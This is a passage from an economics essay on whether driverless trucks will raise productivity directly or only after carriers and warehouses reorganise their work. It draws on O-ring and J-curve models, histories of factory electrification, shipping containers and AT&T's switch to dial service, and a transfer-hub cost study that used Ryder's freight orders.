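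The 87 per cent figure is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti got their list of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. When they halved the resulting rate of automation, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and little of the result remained. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

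In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who has a fixed number of hours and, when a machine takes over one task of an O-ring job, spreads them over the remaining tasks. Suppose there are four tasks and four hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is then 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine does one task equally well, the worker can spend 80 minutes on each of the other three, and output rises to 2.4. Even a machine that did its task at 43 per cent of the worker's original quality would raise output slightly. Partial automation can therefore raise wages, and because automating one task changes the return to automating the next, firms may adopt several machines at once after a long period without any.

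Highway truckers would get little of this benefit, because a driver with spare time cannot speed up a warehouse's forklifts, and a driverless truck has no driver aboard to use the time. Parcel delivery fits the model better. A courier who no longer had to steer could stay in the van and sort boxes between stops, finishing the round sooner.

The gain from automating a task also depends on how many other tasks remain in the job. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that a firm gains much more from automating the last task in a job than from automating one of twenty, because it saves the wage only when no tasks are left for the worker. Imas puts long-haul trucking among the jobs most at risk, arguing that drivers do little besides drive while other people handle the loading and logistics. If that is right, there is hardly anything left to reorganise once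 a truck can drive itself.

The grounds are partly sound and fit Viscelli's findings on long-distance truckload work, but they leave out the waiting, the inspections and the time spent on hand. The argument about incentives can also support the opposite conclusion. Once a carrier has automated the driving, it gains most by eliminating whatever still keeps a person on the payroll, so it would have good reason to reorganise the rest of the job soon afterwards.

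### Point solutions and system solutions

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who wrote *Power and Prediction*, sort uses of a new technology by how much else has to change. Gaskell summarises their definitions in *To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change*. A point solution improves an existing procedure, and a firm can adopt it without changing anything else. An application solution is a new procedure that a firm can also adopt independently. A system solution works only if the firm changes other procedures that depend on the one it improves. Goldfarb told the Institution of Engineering and Technology's magazine, in *The AI Revolution May Take Longer Than You Think*, that adding AI to an existing system usually gets a company, at best, "what you've always done, but a little bit better".

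Driverless trucking includes examples of all three kinds of solution. An automated truck that carries a driver resting in the sleeper berth is a point solution, because customers notice no difference. Transfer hubs, which leave the docks as they are, come close to an application solution. Dock-to-dock driverless service with night staff and drop-and-hook at every customer is a system solution, and so are the relocated warehouses that Viscelli expected. *Power and Prediction* argues that true transformation comes only with system solutions. That judgement is based on other industries, and the hub model will be a fair test of it. On the ten-hour haul in the example, about half of the gain in loads per truck came without any change at the customer's site.

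The difficulty of changing a whole system also depends on how tightly its parts connect. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, modelled an organisation whose tasks affect one another. Relying on AI makes decisions vary more, since the AI responds to circumstances that a fixed routine would ignore, and this causes trouble for anyone whose own work depends on those decisions. A modular organisation, in which each part can carry on without knowing what the others are doing, suffers less. A spare loaded trailer has this effect in trucking. The warehouse can fill it in the afternoon and a truck can collect it at three in the morning, so neither has to keep to the other's timetable. (This still requires somebody on shift to release the trailer.)

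Handovers also add costs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps and finds that the gain from automating one step depends on whether the steps next to it can be automated in the same unbroken chain. The gains arrive only after the AI becomes reliable enough to make longer chains worthwhile. When a driverless truck runs only between hubs, local drivers still cover each end of the trip, and each hub adds a trailer swap, a yard and perhaps a wait. Automating the last ten miles to the customer would save only a few minutes of driving, but it would remove both the local driver and the handover, so on this theory a truck that can manage city streets is worth much more than the extra miles suggest.

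Carriers may see little benefit from reorganising until they do a lot of it at once. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), Gans models a firm that can redraw the boundaries between jobs as technology improves. He finds that the savings from redrawing them are usually tiny compared with the direct effect of the technology, because a firm starts near its cheapest arrangement, where small shifts barely change the cost. For example, moving ten minutes of inspection from the driver to a mechanic saves almost nothing. The savings can be larger when the number of jobs changes, or when a standard way of handing over work makes a new division of labour possible. Removing the driver altogether would change the number of jobs, and an agreed procedure for exchanging trailers between carriers and warehouses could allow them to divide the work differently.

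### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation takes money and staff time before it produces any measured gains. Suppose a carrier moves 100 units of freight a year with 100 units of labour and equipment. It then spends two years preparing for driverless trucks by mapping yards, writing new procedures and training staff. This takes an extra 10 units of input a year without moving more freight. From the fourth year, the carrier moves the same freight with 80 units of input.

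| Year | Freight | New routines created | Measured inputs | Use of past routines | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.20 |

Official statistics count the extra staff as an input but do not count the routines they write as an output. Measured productivity (freight divided by measured inputs) therefore drops by 9 per cent, although true productivity, which counts the routines as output, has not changed. In year four the error reverses, because the carrier now depends on 20 units' worth of routines that do not appear in its accounts. A fair charge for using them might be 3 units a year, and leaving it out raises measured productivity to 1.25, when true productivity is 1.20. Between years three and four, measured productivity grows by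 37 per cent and true productivity by 20 per cent.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, call this pattern a J-curve because measured productivity dips before it climbs. They derived the error for a whole economy. Measured growth in total factor productivity minus true growth equals one quantity less another:

(unmeasured capital's share of output × growth of its stock) − (unmeasured investment's share of output × growth of that investment)

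Early on, firms invest heavily in new routines, so the investment term dominates and the statistics understate growth. Later, investment levels off while the stock of intangible capital is still growing, and the statistics overstate growth. If neither is growing, the error disappears. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the same economists adjusted US data for the intangible capital that goes with computer hardware and software, and found that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official level.

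The earlier paper uses autonomous vehicles as an example. It cites a Brookings Institution estimate that companies invested more than $80 billion in the technology between 2014 and 2017, when hardly any customers were using it. If all that money had paid for labour, it would have lowered measured US labour productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The paper also predicts that the early years of production will add more labour than they remove, because developers hire engineers and software staff, factories are slow at building an unfamiliar vehicle, and the few vehicles on the road replace few drivers. If a developer and its suppliers employ 1,000 people and each truck replaces two drivers, the fleet must exceed 500 trucks to save any labour. Few driverless truck fleets are close to that size.

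Low measured productivity in the next few years would therefore not prove that reorganisation is the obstacle. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that productivity gains are delayed both by the time it takes to build enough of the new machines and by the time it takes to invent and install what goes with them. A dip caused by engineers' salaries would look much like a dip caused by retraining dock staff. Telling them apart would require comparing carriers that run similar driverless trucks but have changed their yards and contracts to different degrees.

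The direct effect alone is not trivial. They estimated that replacing two million drivers would raise US labour productivity by 1.7 per cent, even without any change to the way firms organise transport. They also warn that reorganisation on this scale usually fails, partly because established firms are so good at the old way of working. A new carrier with no drivers to redeploy and no customers used to live loading could avoid much of the cost of reorganising.

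### The case that AI will need less reorganisation

In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argued that advanced AI will break this pattern. He granted that past technologies automated small segments of production, brought modest benefits and required many expensive changes across the economy at the same time. But he argued that an AI that can do everything a person can do would let firms automate many tasks at once, "with fewer costly updates to existing processes". Such a system would take the worker's place without anyone having to redesign the job around the system's limitations.

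He also replied to the weak-links argument. He thought bottlenecks slow growth only if machines remain unable to do a large part of the work, perhaps a quarter or more. If the share is smaller, firms can compensate by running vast numbers of digital workers. Earlier automation also needed scarce engineers to design each machine and fit it into the factory, whereas developers can improve AI by adding computing power. And as automation makes some tasks cheap, the remaining ones become relatively more valuable, so investors will put money into automating them. Tasks that are hard to automate would then delay the gains, but the gains would arrive more suddenly once the last of those tasks was automated.

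Clancy replied that much of this was true of earlier automation too. Machines took over work on docks and assembly lines, firms could in principle build as many as they liked, and rising wages gave firms a strong reason to automate whatever was left. Yet American growth stayed at about 2 per cent a year. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down, including the need for physical work, a lack of data about jobs nobody has written down, processes that take a fixed amount of time, licensing rules, and customers who prefer to deal with people. He said none of these would be enough on its own, but there are a great many, and most are invisible to anyone who doesn't know the industry.

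Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether AI that could do most or all human tasks would cause explosive growth, which they defined as at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. Besiroglu first put the probability at 65 per cent, but by the end called anything from 25 to 75 per cent reasonable. Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) partly supports each of them. In its model, data-driven automation can produce explosive growth, but the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly, even in an economy heading for full automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because the blogger expects automation to come sooner.

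Today's driverless trucks are the older kind of automation in Besiroglu's distinction. They only drive, and leave the strapping, inspecting and negotiating to others, so his argument gives no reason to expect them to avoid the need for reorganisation. The argument would apply to a robot that could do everything a driver does, including the work outside the cab. Developers are already working on machines for some of that work, such as loading.

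Suppose such a robot existed and the driverless truck still cost $400 a day, as in the example. The truck would need no attendant at the dock, so a load would cost about $145 with live loading and $82 with drop-and-hook, compared with $354 for a human driver and live loading. Roughly three-quarters of the total saving would then come without any change by the customer. For the driverless truck that needs an attendant, the share is about a third. On a short haul, then, how much of the saving requires reorganisation depends largely on how many of the driver's other tasks machines can do.

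Clancy's reply still has some force, because the robot would spend as long at a slow dock as a person does, and the truck would carry 2.75 loads a day instead of 4.9. The warehouse would also have to agree to let the robot onto its premises, decide who is liable if the robot drops a pallet, and accept the robot's report on a damage claim. One customer could solve each of these small problems in a month, but a carrier with a thousand customers would have to solve them a thousand times unless the industry agreed on a standard.

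It is also unclear whether money would flow to this bottleneck, as Besiroglu's argument requires. At the prices in the example, an hour's wait costs a carrier about $44 if it pays the driver for waiting, of which $14 is for the truck. With the robot, the hour costs $18, so the carrier would have less reason to press for faster docks. It would have more reason only if it does not pay drivers for waiting now, or if it has enough freight to fill the hours saved.

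## What earlier technologies show: factory electricity, containers, telephone switching and computers

The theory explains why automating one task may bring little gain by itself, but not how much of the gain usually comes only after the surrounding work changes, or how long that takes. Economists who expect a long delay tend to argue from history, and their favourite example is American factories' move from steam power to electricity between the 1880s and the 1920s.

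### Electric motors in factories

A nineteenth-century factory had one large source of power, usually a steam engine or a water wheel, which turned iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains how this system dictated the way people worked. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the job called for a different order. All the shafts and belts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a room or the entire plant.

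Factory owners probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first they mostly put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s some firms moved to group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. A few gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, which did away with the shafts.

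Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of total cost. The larger gains came once the shafts had gone, because owners could then place machines in the order of the work, run overhead cranes through the space the shafts had occupied, and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports and found that output often rose by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. That figure is probably too high, because Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, and satisfied customers are more likely than disappointed ones to speak at engineering meetings.

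Devine estimated that driving machinery, including equipment and upkeep, made up less than a tenth of production cost, and probably nearer a twentieth. In the short-haul trucking example used earlier, the hours at the wheel alone made up $120 of the $354 cost of a load, or about a third. A carrier can therefore gain a good deal by replacing the driver with a computer and changing nothing else, while factory owners gained almost nothing from only replacing the engine with a motor. Factory electricity is a strong example of reorganisation producing almost the whole gain, but a poor guide to how much of the gain reorganisation will produce in trucking.

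Factories took decades to switch to electric motors. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that motors supplied about 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904. The share reached 25 per cent in 1909, passed half around 1919 and came close to 80 per cent in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives two main reasons for the slow start. Electricity stayed expensive until large regional power stations brought the price down after about 1914. Factories built around shafts also still worked, so replacing them was not profitable until the investment boom of the 1920s. Meanwhile, many owners added motors to their old equipment and kept both.

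Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions. In 15 of 17 groups, factories also needed less capital per unit of output, reversing the earlier trend. This would be expected if materials were moving through the buildings faster, and the industries that electrified most tended to reduce their capital needs most. For the whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found about 25 years of slow growth in output per hour, then fast growth from 1915 to 1924, a slowdown, and fast growth again from 1933 to 1940.

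Industrial wages also rose while factories were electrifying. After 1920 they were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright link this to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which the First World War interrupted and new laws then stopped. Expensive labour gave firms a reason to reorganise at the same time as cheap power made it possible. Nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

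Other countries electrified their factories but had smaller productivity gains. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year before 1914 to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937. By the end of the 1930s British factories used electric power about as much as American ones did, yet their productivity had never grown nearly as fast as American productivity did in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of coping with high wages and could hire more workers with a secondary education, who adapted easily to changing routines.

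Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found that its spread brought no general productivity boost and that gains varied widely between countries. Their *Electricity Diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* had linked electricity to faster growth in output per hour in the United States, Britain and Japan, but not in Germany.

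Countries may have differed in how well they reorganised, which could explain why productivity rose in some and not in others. Testing this would require measuring reorganisation separately from productivity, and national statistics from the 1920s do not allow that. Without a separate measure, any rise in productivity can be attributed to reorganisation and any failure to rise to a lack of it, so no result could count against the theory.

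A more serious challenge comes from a study of American counties, *Powering Up Productivity*, by Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues. They compared industries that had used a lot of energy before electricity with those that had used little, in places near to and far from early hydroelectric plants, from 1890 to 1940. Output per worker rose quickly where power became available, and the gain lasted. New capital and organisational changes also followed quickly and may have contributed to the gain.

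If that is right, much of the delay in electricity's productivity gains came before factories had cheap power, and firms learned to use it fairly fast once they had it. For driverless trucks, the equivalent would be a long wait for reliable vehicles and approved routes, followed by a fairly quick rearrangement of yards and docks wherever the trucks operate. The gains would still depend on reorganisation, but reorganising would not delay them for long.

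### Shipping containers

The container is the closest parallel in freight. Until the 1950s, dock workers moved most general cargo on and off ships piece by piece, in sacks, crates and barrels. In April 1956 Malcom McLean, who had built up a large trucking company, sent 58 steel boxes from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. Marc Levinson's history *The Box* (2006) reports that loading them cost about 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 a ton for loose cargo on an ordinary ship.

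Container cranes were of no use until cargo came in containers, so shipping lines had to change the equipment and the work together. They ordered ships with vertical slots for containers, and ports installed large quayside cranes. Containers needed acres of open ground, so traffic left the narrow piers of Manhattan and Brooklyn for new terminals in New Jersey. The first operators used containers of different lengths, so the industry spent much of the 1960s agreeing on international standards, including the 20-foot and 40-foot containers still in use. Manufacturers began packing containers at their factories or at inland warehouses, so cargo no longer had to be sorted in waterfront sheds.

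Container shipping also required changes to labour agreements. On the West Coast, the longshoremen's union agreed in 1960 to let employers bring in machinery and drop restrictive work rules. In return, employers paid into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. On the East Coast, the union won rules reserving the packing and unpacking of many containers within 50 miles of a port for its members, and courts were still hearing disputes about those rules in the 1980s. Driverless trucks raise the same issue of who handles the freight, where, and under what contract.

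Regular container service across the Atlantic began in 1966, ten years after McLean's first voyage, and countries were still opening their first container ports in the 1980s. Daniel Bernhofen, Zouheir El-Sahli and Richard Kneller used these differences in timing to estimate how containers affected trade. In a 2013 working paper on 22 industrial countries, they associated containers with a 320 per cent rise in trade between two countries over the first five years and 790 per cent over 20 years.

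These figures probably overstate the effect of the container alone. Governments and port authorities built container terminals where they expected trade to grow, which would inflate the estimate. The economist David Hummels found in 2007 that ocean freight rates had fallen surprisingly little over these decades, partly because fuel became more expensive. Some of the benefit came as faster and more reliable delivery, which freight rates do not capture. Trade volumes are also not a measure of productivity.

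The container resembles drop-and-hook more than it resembles a driverless truck, because it let shippers fill the box while the ship was earning money elsewhere but left people steering the ships, trains and trucks. Its history is good evidence that slow loading can limit how much work expensive vehicles do, and that changing the loading can be worth more than improving the vehicle. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a computer takes over the steering. American truckers also start with an advantage that the container lines lacked, a standard coupling that lets almost any highway tractor pull almost any trailer.

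### Why AT&T took decades to replace its operators

Telephone operators, like truck drivers, had one main task and many smaller ones. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, but they also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who had trouble. By 1920 about 65 per cent of American telephone workers with a known occupation were operators. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, took nearly 60 years to replace them with machines, using technology that was already 30 years old when it began. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used the company's archives to find out why.

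Almon Strowger invented automatic switching in 1889. AT&T opened its first dial service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978. Part of the 30-year gap between the invention and AT&T's first dial service was ordinary engineering delay. In AT&T's tests in the early 1900s, the machines didn't save much money or give better service than operators. They matched operators for speed and accuracy only towards 1917, when the company began recommending them for large cities.

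The telephone company had to rebuild its business around automatic switches. It needed new handsets, new directories and sometimes new buildings. Callers had to learn to dial, and some resented doing the operator's work. Billing and emergency calls needed new procedures because operators no longer answered every call. Automatic switching also replaced wages with capital costs, which mattered because regulators set prices.

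One of the least obvious obstacles to automatic switching was the telephone number. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial had only ten positions. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. A trucking company might meet similarly unexpected obstacles, such as a delivery form that requires a driver's signature.

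Feigenbaum and Gross put the argument into a simple model, in which a firm's several activities all depend on one central task. Automating any task saves α/2. Doing the central task and an activity both by hand or both by machine saves a further β, because they fit together. Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.2, and each activity would cost 1 without these savings. When people do everything, each activity costs 0.80. If the firm automates only the central task, the cost rises to 0.85, because it saves 0.15 but loses the 0.20 from doing both the same way. If it automates everything, the cost falls to 0.50, before counting the price of the machines. Automating only part of the work never pays when β is larger than α/2.

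Highway trucking probably differs from telephone switching in this respect. As in the short-haul example, a driverless truck can save money even if the dock is unchanged, whereas an automatic exchange could not serve customers whose telephones had no dials. The model fits dock-to-dock service better, because a driverless truck may be worse than useless if it reaches a site where nobody can release it or sign for its load.

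Even after AT&T had worked out a standard procedure, automatic switching spread slowly, serving 32 per cent of the network by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The rest took nearly four more decades. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this last stretch mainly to the economics of small exchanges. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion pairs. Operators struggled with that complexity, so machines saved most in big cities, while a few operators could manage well enough in a small town. The last 40 years are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to reorganise, but they do suggest that driverless trucks may stay confined to busy corridors long after the technology works, because thin routes do not repay the investment.

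The evidence on the results of dial service concerns jobs, not productivity. Feigenbaum and Gross used newspaper reports to date its arrival in hundreds of cities and matched the dates to census records. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half. AT&T's engineers had expected machines to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 per cent, but they were forecasting for large cities, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The remaining operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, and telephone companies hired more clerks and mechanics. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, the same economists found that young women who entered the labour market after the change found other work, mostly in offices and services. But ten years on, those who had already been working as operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations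 or out of work.

AT&T was an unusual case because it was a regulated monopoly, but that did not obviously slow its automation. Regulators let it earn a return on its capital, which should have encouraged it to invest in machines, and it made its own equipment, so it did not have to bargain with suppliers. It could also order changes throughout its own network. A freight carrier cannot order its customers to change their warehouses, although a new carrier would have no old fleet to convert.

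### Computers, in offices and in trucks

Economists could follow individual firms as they adopted computers, whereas historians of electricity and telephones have to infer the effect of reorganisation from industry totals and company records. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt (2003) compared changes in firms' computer investment with changes in their productivity over periods of different lengths. The gain was small over one year, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that it grew over longer periods and peaked at about seven years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms needed the time to change their business processes. When companies install large planning systems, they almost always spend several times as much on redesigning processes and training staff as on the hardware and software.

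The seven-year figure has two weaknesses. Firms that buy many computers may be better run in other ways, so good management could explain both the computers and the later growth. Errors in the data also distort one-year changes more than seven-year changes, which would make the gain appear to grow over time even if it all came at once.

Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) studied the reorganisation more directly. They found that computers, skilled workers and new ways of organising work were complements in the sense used earlier, because firms tended to invest in all three together and were more productive when they did. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang (2002) found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about ten dollars of stock-market value. They attributed the other nine dollars mostly to intangible capital, such as trained staff and new routines. Some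 of it may instead reflect investors' enthusiasm for firms that were already doing well, especially during the 1990s stock-market boom.

The gains appeared in the national figures only after a delay. Output per hour in the United States grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, more than 30 years after the invention of the integrated circuit, and then by only 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2016. Part of the delay was the time it took to buy enough computers. Computers provided only 0.56 per cent of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979, compared with 18.4 per cent in 1992, according to figures David cites.

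David also blamed the slow productivity gains from computers on the way offices used them. Companies began with the uses that disrupted their organisation least, and many used personal computers as little more than terminals for an old mainframe. He compared this to group drive, in which factory owners bought electric motors but kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. Driverless trucks that run between hubs while every dock works as before could repeat this pattern, although their direct savings would be far larger than those from the early motors.

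Retailing shows how long a change can take when it needs a new distribution system. In 1999 online shopping made up 0.2 per cent of American retail sales, despite heavy publicity. Its share took nearly two decades to approach 10 per cent, while companies built warehouses and delivery networks and customers got used to buying online. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that warehouse clubs and supercentres changed American retailing more than the internet did during those years.

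The most relevant computer study concerns trucks. Thomas Hubbard's *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* (2003) measured how on-board computers affected truck utilisation. The more advanced ones showed dispatchers where each truck was and let them send new instructions to the driver on the road. Dispatchers could then find a load for a truck that would otherwise have run empty or waited. By 1997 these computers had raised utilisation by about 13 per cent among the trucks that had them, and by about 3 per cent across the industry.

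The estimated gain was smaller for 1992, so the returns to adoption seem to have arrived with a lag. Much of the gain came from certain kinds of haul. Both findings fit the idea that carriers must learn how to use a new machine. But the reorganisation was modest. It took place mainly in the dispatcher's office, did not change the customers' docks, and took years rather than decades.

A 13 per cent gain in utilisation would take the lone driver on the El Paso run from 42 to about 47 per cent, far below the 71 per cent of a driverless truck with four-hour turnarounds.

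### Is the pattern real, or a choice of famous examples?

Some technologies bring big gains without much reorganisation of work. A study of only electricity, containers and computers would miss them, because historians of technology mostly write about inventions that changed the world, and those almost by definition change how people work. Feigenbaum and Gross mention some counterexamples. American farmers quickly adopted hybrid seed corn wherever it suited the local climate, with little change to their methods. Vaccines and antibiotics spread fast in the mid-twentieth century and saved many lives without any great change in medical practice.

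Driverless trucks require less reorganisation of work on a parcel company's runs between its own terminals than on a run from a small factory to a city shop. The terminal runs are closer to the case of hybrid corn, which farmers could plant without greatly changing how they worked. The run to the shop is closer to that of the electric motor, which brought its full productivity gains only after factories reorganised production around it.

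Early French cotton mills offer a fairer test because they can be compared with other industries. Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer studied French industry between about 1800 and the 1840s in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (2020). People had spun cotton at home, but the new spinning machines required factories, and nobody knew how to lay one out, keep the machines supplied or manage a large workforce. The comparison industries, metalworking and papermaking, also adopted new technology in these years, but their workers were already in plants.

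The first cotton mills varied enormously in productivity, and many performed very poorly. Over the following decades the industry's productivity rose mainly because the worst mills closed and new ones copied better designs. Metalworking and papermaking, which adopted new machines but kept familiar workplaces, did not follow this pattern. This supports the view that the need to reorganise delayed the gains in cotton.

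The study also suggests that new entrants are likely to gain more than existing operators. The cotton industry improved largely because some mills closed and new ones opened, rather than because existing mills got better. If trucking follows the same pattern, the average driverless operation could look disappointing for years while a few well-designed ones do very well, so an early average would be a poor forecast of what the technology can do.

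### Are the delays getting shorter?

People often quote a single number for how long a new technology takes to pay off, but the historical delays measure different things.

| Delay | Years | Measured from and to |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic switching, before AT&T used it | 30 | Invention (1889) to first AT&T dial service (1919) |
| Automatic switching, spread within AT&T | 20 | First dial service to just over half of exchanges (1939) |
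| Electric motors in American factories | 36 | First use (1883) to just over half of driving power (1919) |
| Containers | 10 | First voyage (1956) to regular Atlantic service (1966) |
| Computers inside a firm | About 7 | Investment to the largest measured gain |

If driverless trucks followed the computer timeline, counting from Aurora's first commercial runs in 2025, early adopters would see their best results around 2032. On the electricity timeline, driverless trucks would reach half of their market around 2061. These dates are compatible because the first describes a single firm and the second a whole industry, so a forecast is not much use unless it is clear which of the two it covers.

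National productivity responded to the steam engine about 140 years after its invention, and to electricity and computers after 40 to 50 years each. Three cases are too few to show whether such delays are getting shorter, and the starting dates are debatable.

There are better reasons to expect a shorter delay in trucking. Carriers usually replace highway tractors within about a decade, while factory buildings last much longer, so equipment that still works should delay the change less in trucking than it did in the switch to unit drive. Warehouses and loading docks last for decades, however, and may become the obstacle. Later adopters can also learn from earlier ones. David and Wright note that Britain electrified its factories faster than the United States once it had a national power grid, because it did not have to repeat the pioneer's mistakes. AT&T similarly developed a procedure that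 it could reuse in one city after another.

David, who did more than anyone to popularise the electricity comparison, warned against using it to make forecasts, because the similarities between the two histories might be coincidence and the pace of any new technology depends on decisions that firms and governments have not yet made. He thought the comparison could show only that it was too early to be disappointed. He also showed algebraically that a cost-saving technology has its largest effect on productivity growth only after more than half of its market has adopted it. With a few hundred driverless trucks on the road, national statistics would not yet show any effect, however well carriers had reorganised.

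The best recent evidence on delays comes from American factories that adopted AI. Kristina McElheran and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) reports that factories became less productive and less profitable at first after adopting it. They held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, which suggests that managers were rearranging production and had not yet made it run smoothly. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others. This is the J-curve again in individual plants, but here the early dip was a real loss and not only a gap in the statistics.

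The study could measure later gains only in the factories that survived. If AI helped drive some early adopters out of business, the survivors' growth overstates the typical gain. The data also end in 2021, before the recent generation of AI models, and cover factories rather than freight. They are more useful for explaining why plants do worse at first than for predicting how long the decline would last today.

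The losses fell mainly on older firms. About a third of the loss at older factories came from abandoning established management practices, such as tracking production targets and performance, when they adopted AI. A long-established carrier could make the same mistake if it stopped keeping inspection records or checking deliveries when it replaced its drivers, assuming that self-driving trucks made these practices unnecessary.

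## Model estimates of the saving, from one freight network to the whole economy

Past cases suggest that productivity gains often come only after work is reorganised, but they do not show how large the gains from driverless trucks will be. Researchers have built models to estimate these gains, some covering one company's loads and others the whole American economy. The results range from a 44 per cent cut in the cost of certain orders to a rise of about 0.3 per cent in national output. Some models assume that the carrier has already rearranged the driver's remaining work, some include the cost of part of it, and some leave it out.

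### One company's orders

With transfer hubs, a load needs three vehicles instead of one, because local drivers cover both ends of the trip. *Optimizing Freight Operations for Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck, 2021) used real orders to estimate what such a network would save. Ryder, a large American truck-leasing and logistics company, supplied the data and paid for the research.

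The data covered 2,090 orders from the first week of October 2019 in seven southeastern states. Ryder had picked the orders as good candidates for automation, with an average trip of 431 miles, mostly on highways. The researchers scheduled only the 494 orders they called challenging, in which a truck makes one delivery and drives home empty. In a sample order, a driver picked up a trailer in Atlanta that the customer had already loaded, spent two hours unloading in Tennessee and brought the empty trailer back the next day. The challenging orders made up 24 per cent of all orders but 53 per cent of the empty miles.

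For each order, a computer program compared the cost of an ordinary round trip with the cost of going through hubs and chose the cheaper option. Hubs were cheaper for 437 of the 494 orders. The program then assigned those orders to 50 driverless trucks and scheduled the trips to keep empty driving low. A truck could start up to an hour before or after the agreed time, and each loading or unloading took half an hour. An ordinary truck cost $2 a mile, and a driverless truck cost 25 to 40 per cent less.

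In a hypothetical example, an ordinary truck carries a load 300 miles and returns empty, which costs 600 miles at the ordinary rate. If the load goes through hubs instead, local drivers carry it 20 miles at each end. The researchers assumed that a quarter of local driving is empty, so those 40 miles count as 53. The driverless truck drives 290 miles with the load and 140 more to reach its next one, and at a 25 per cent discount those 430 miles count as 323. The hub route therefore costs as much as 376 ordinary miles, a saving of 37 per cent.

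Across the real orders, the saving depended mainly on the discount and hardly at all on the number of hubs.

| Discount on driverless miles | Saving with 17 hubs | Saving with 30 hubs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27% | 29% |
| 30% | 32% | 33% |
| 35% | 35% | 37% |
| 40% | 38% | 40% |

The larger network could serve 468 orders instead of 437, which raised the weekly saving at the lowest discount from about $105,000 to $117,000.

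### Why the saving can exceed the discount

Local drivers still cost the full rate, so a 25 per cent discount on the driverless miles ought to save less than 25 per cent overall. It saved 27 per cent because the trucks also drove fewer miles:

total saving = (fall in total miles ÷ current miles) + discount × (driverless miles ÷ current miles)

Ryder's trucks needed 193,367 miles to serve the 437 orders, and half of those miles were empty. The hub network needed 174,883 miles, of which driverless trucks drove 135,834. The first part of the formula, the cut in total miles, is therefore 9.6 per cent. The driverless miles equal 0.702 of Ryder's total, so the second part is 25 per cent of 0.702, or 17.6 per cent.

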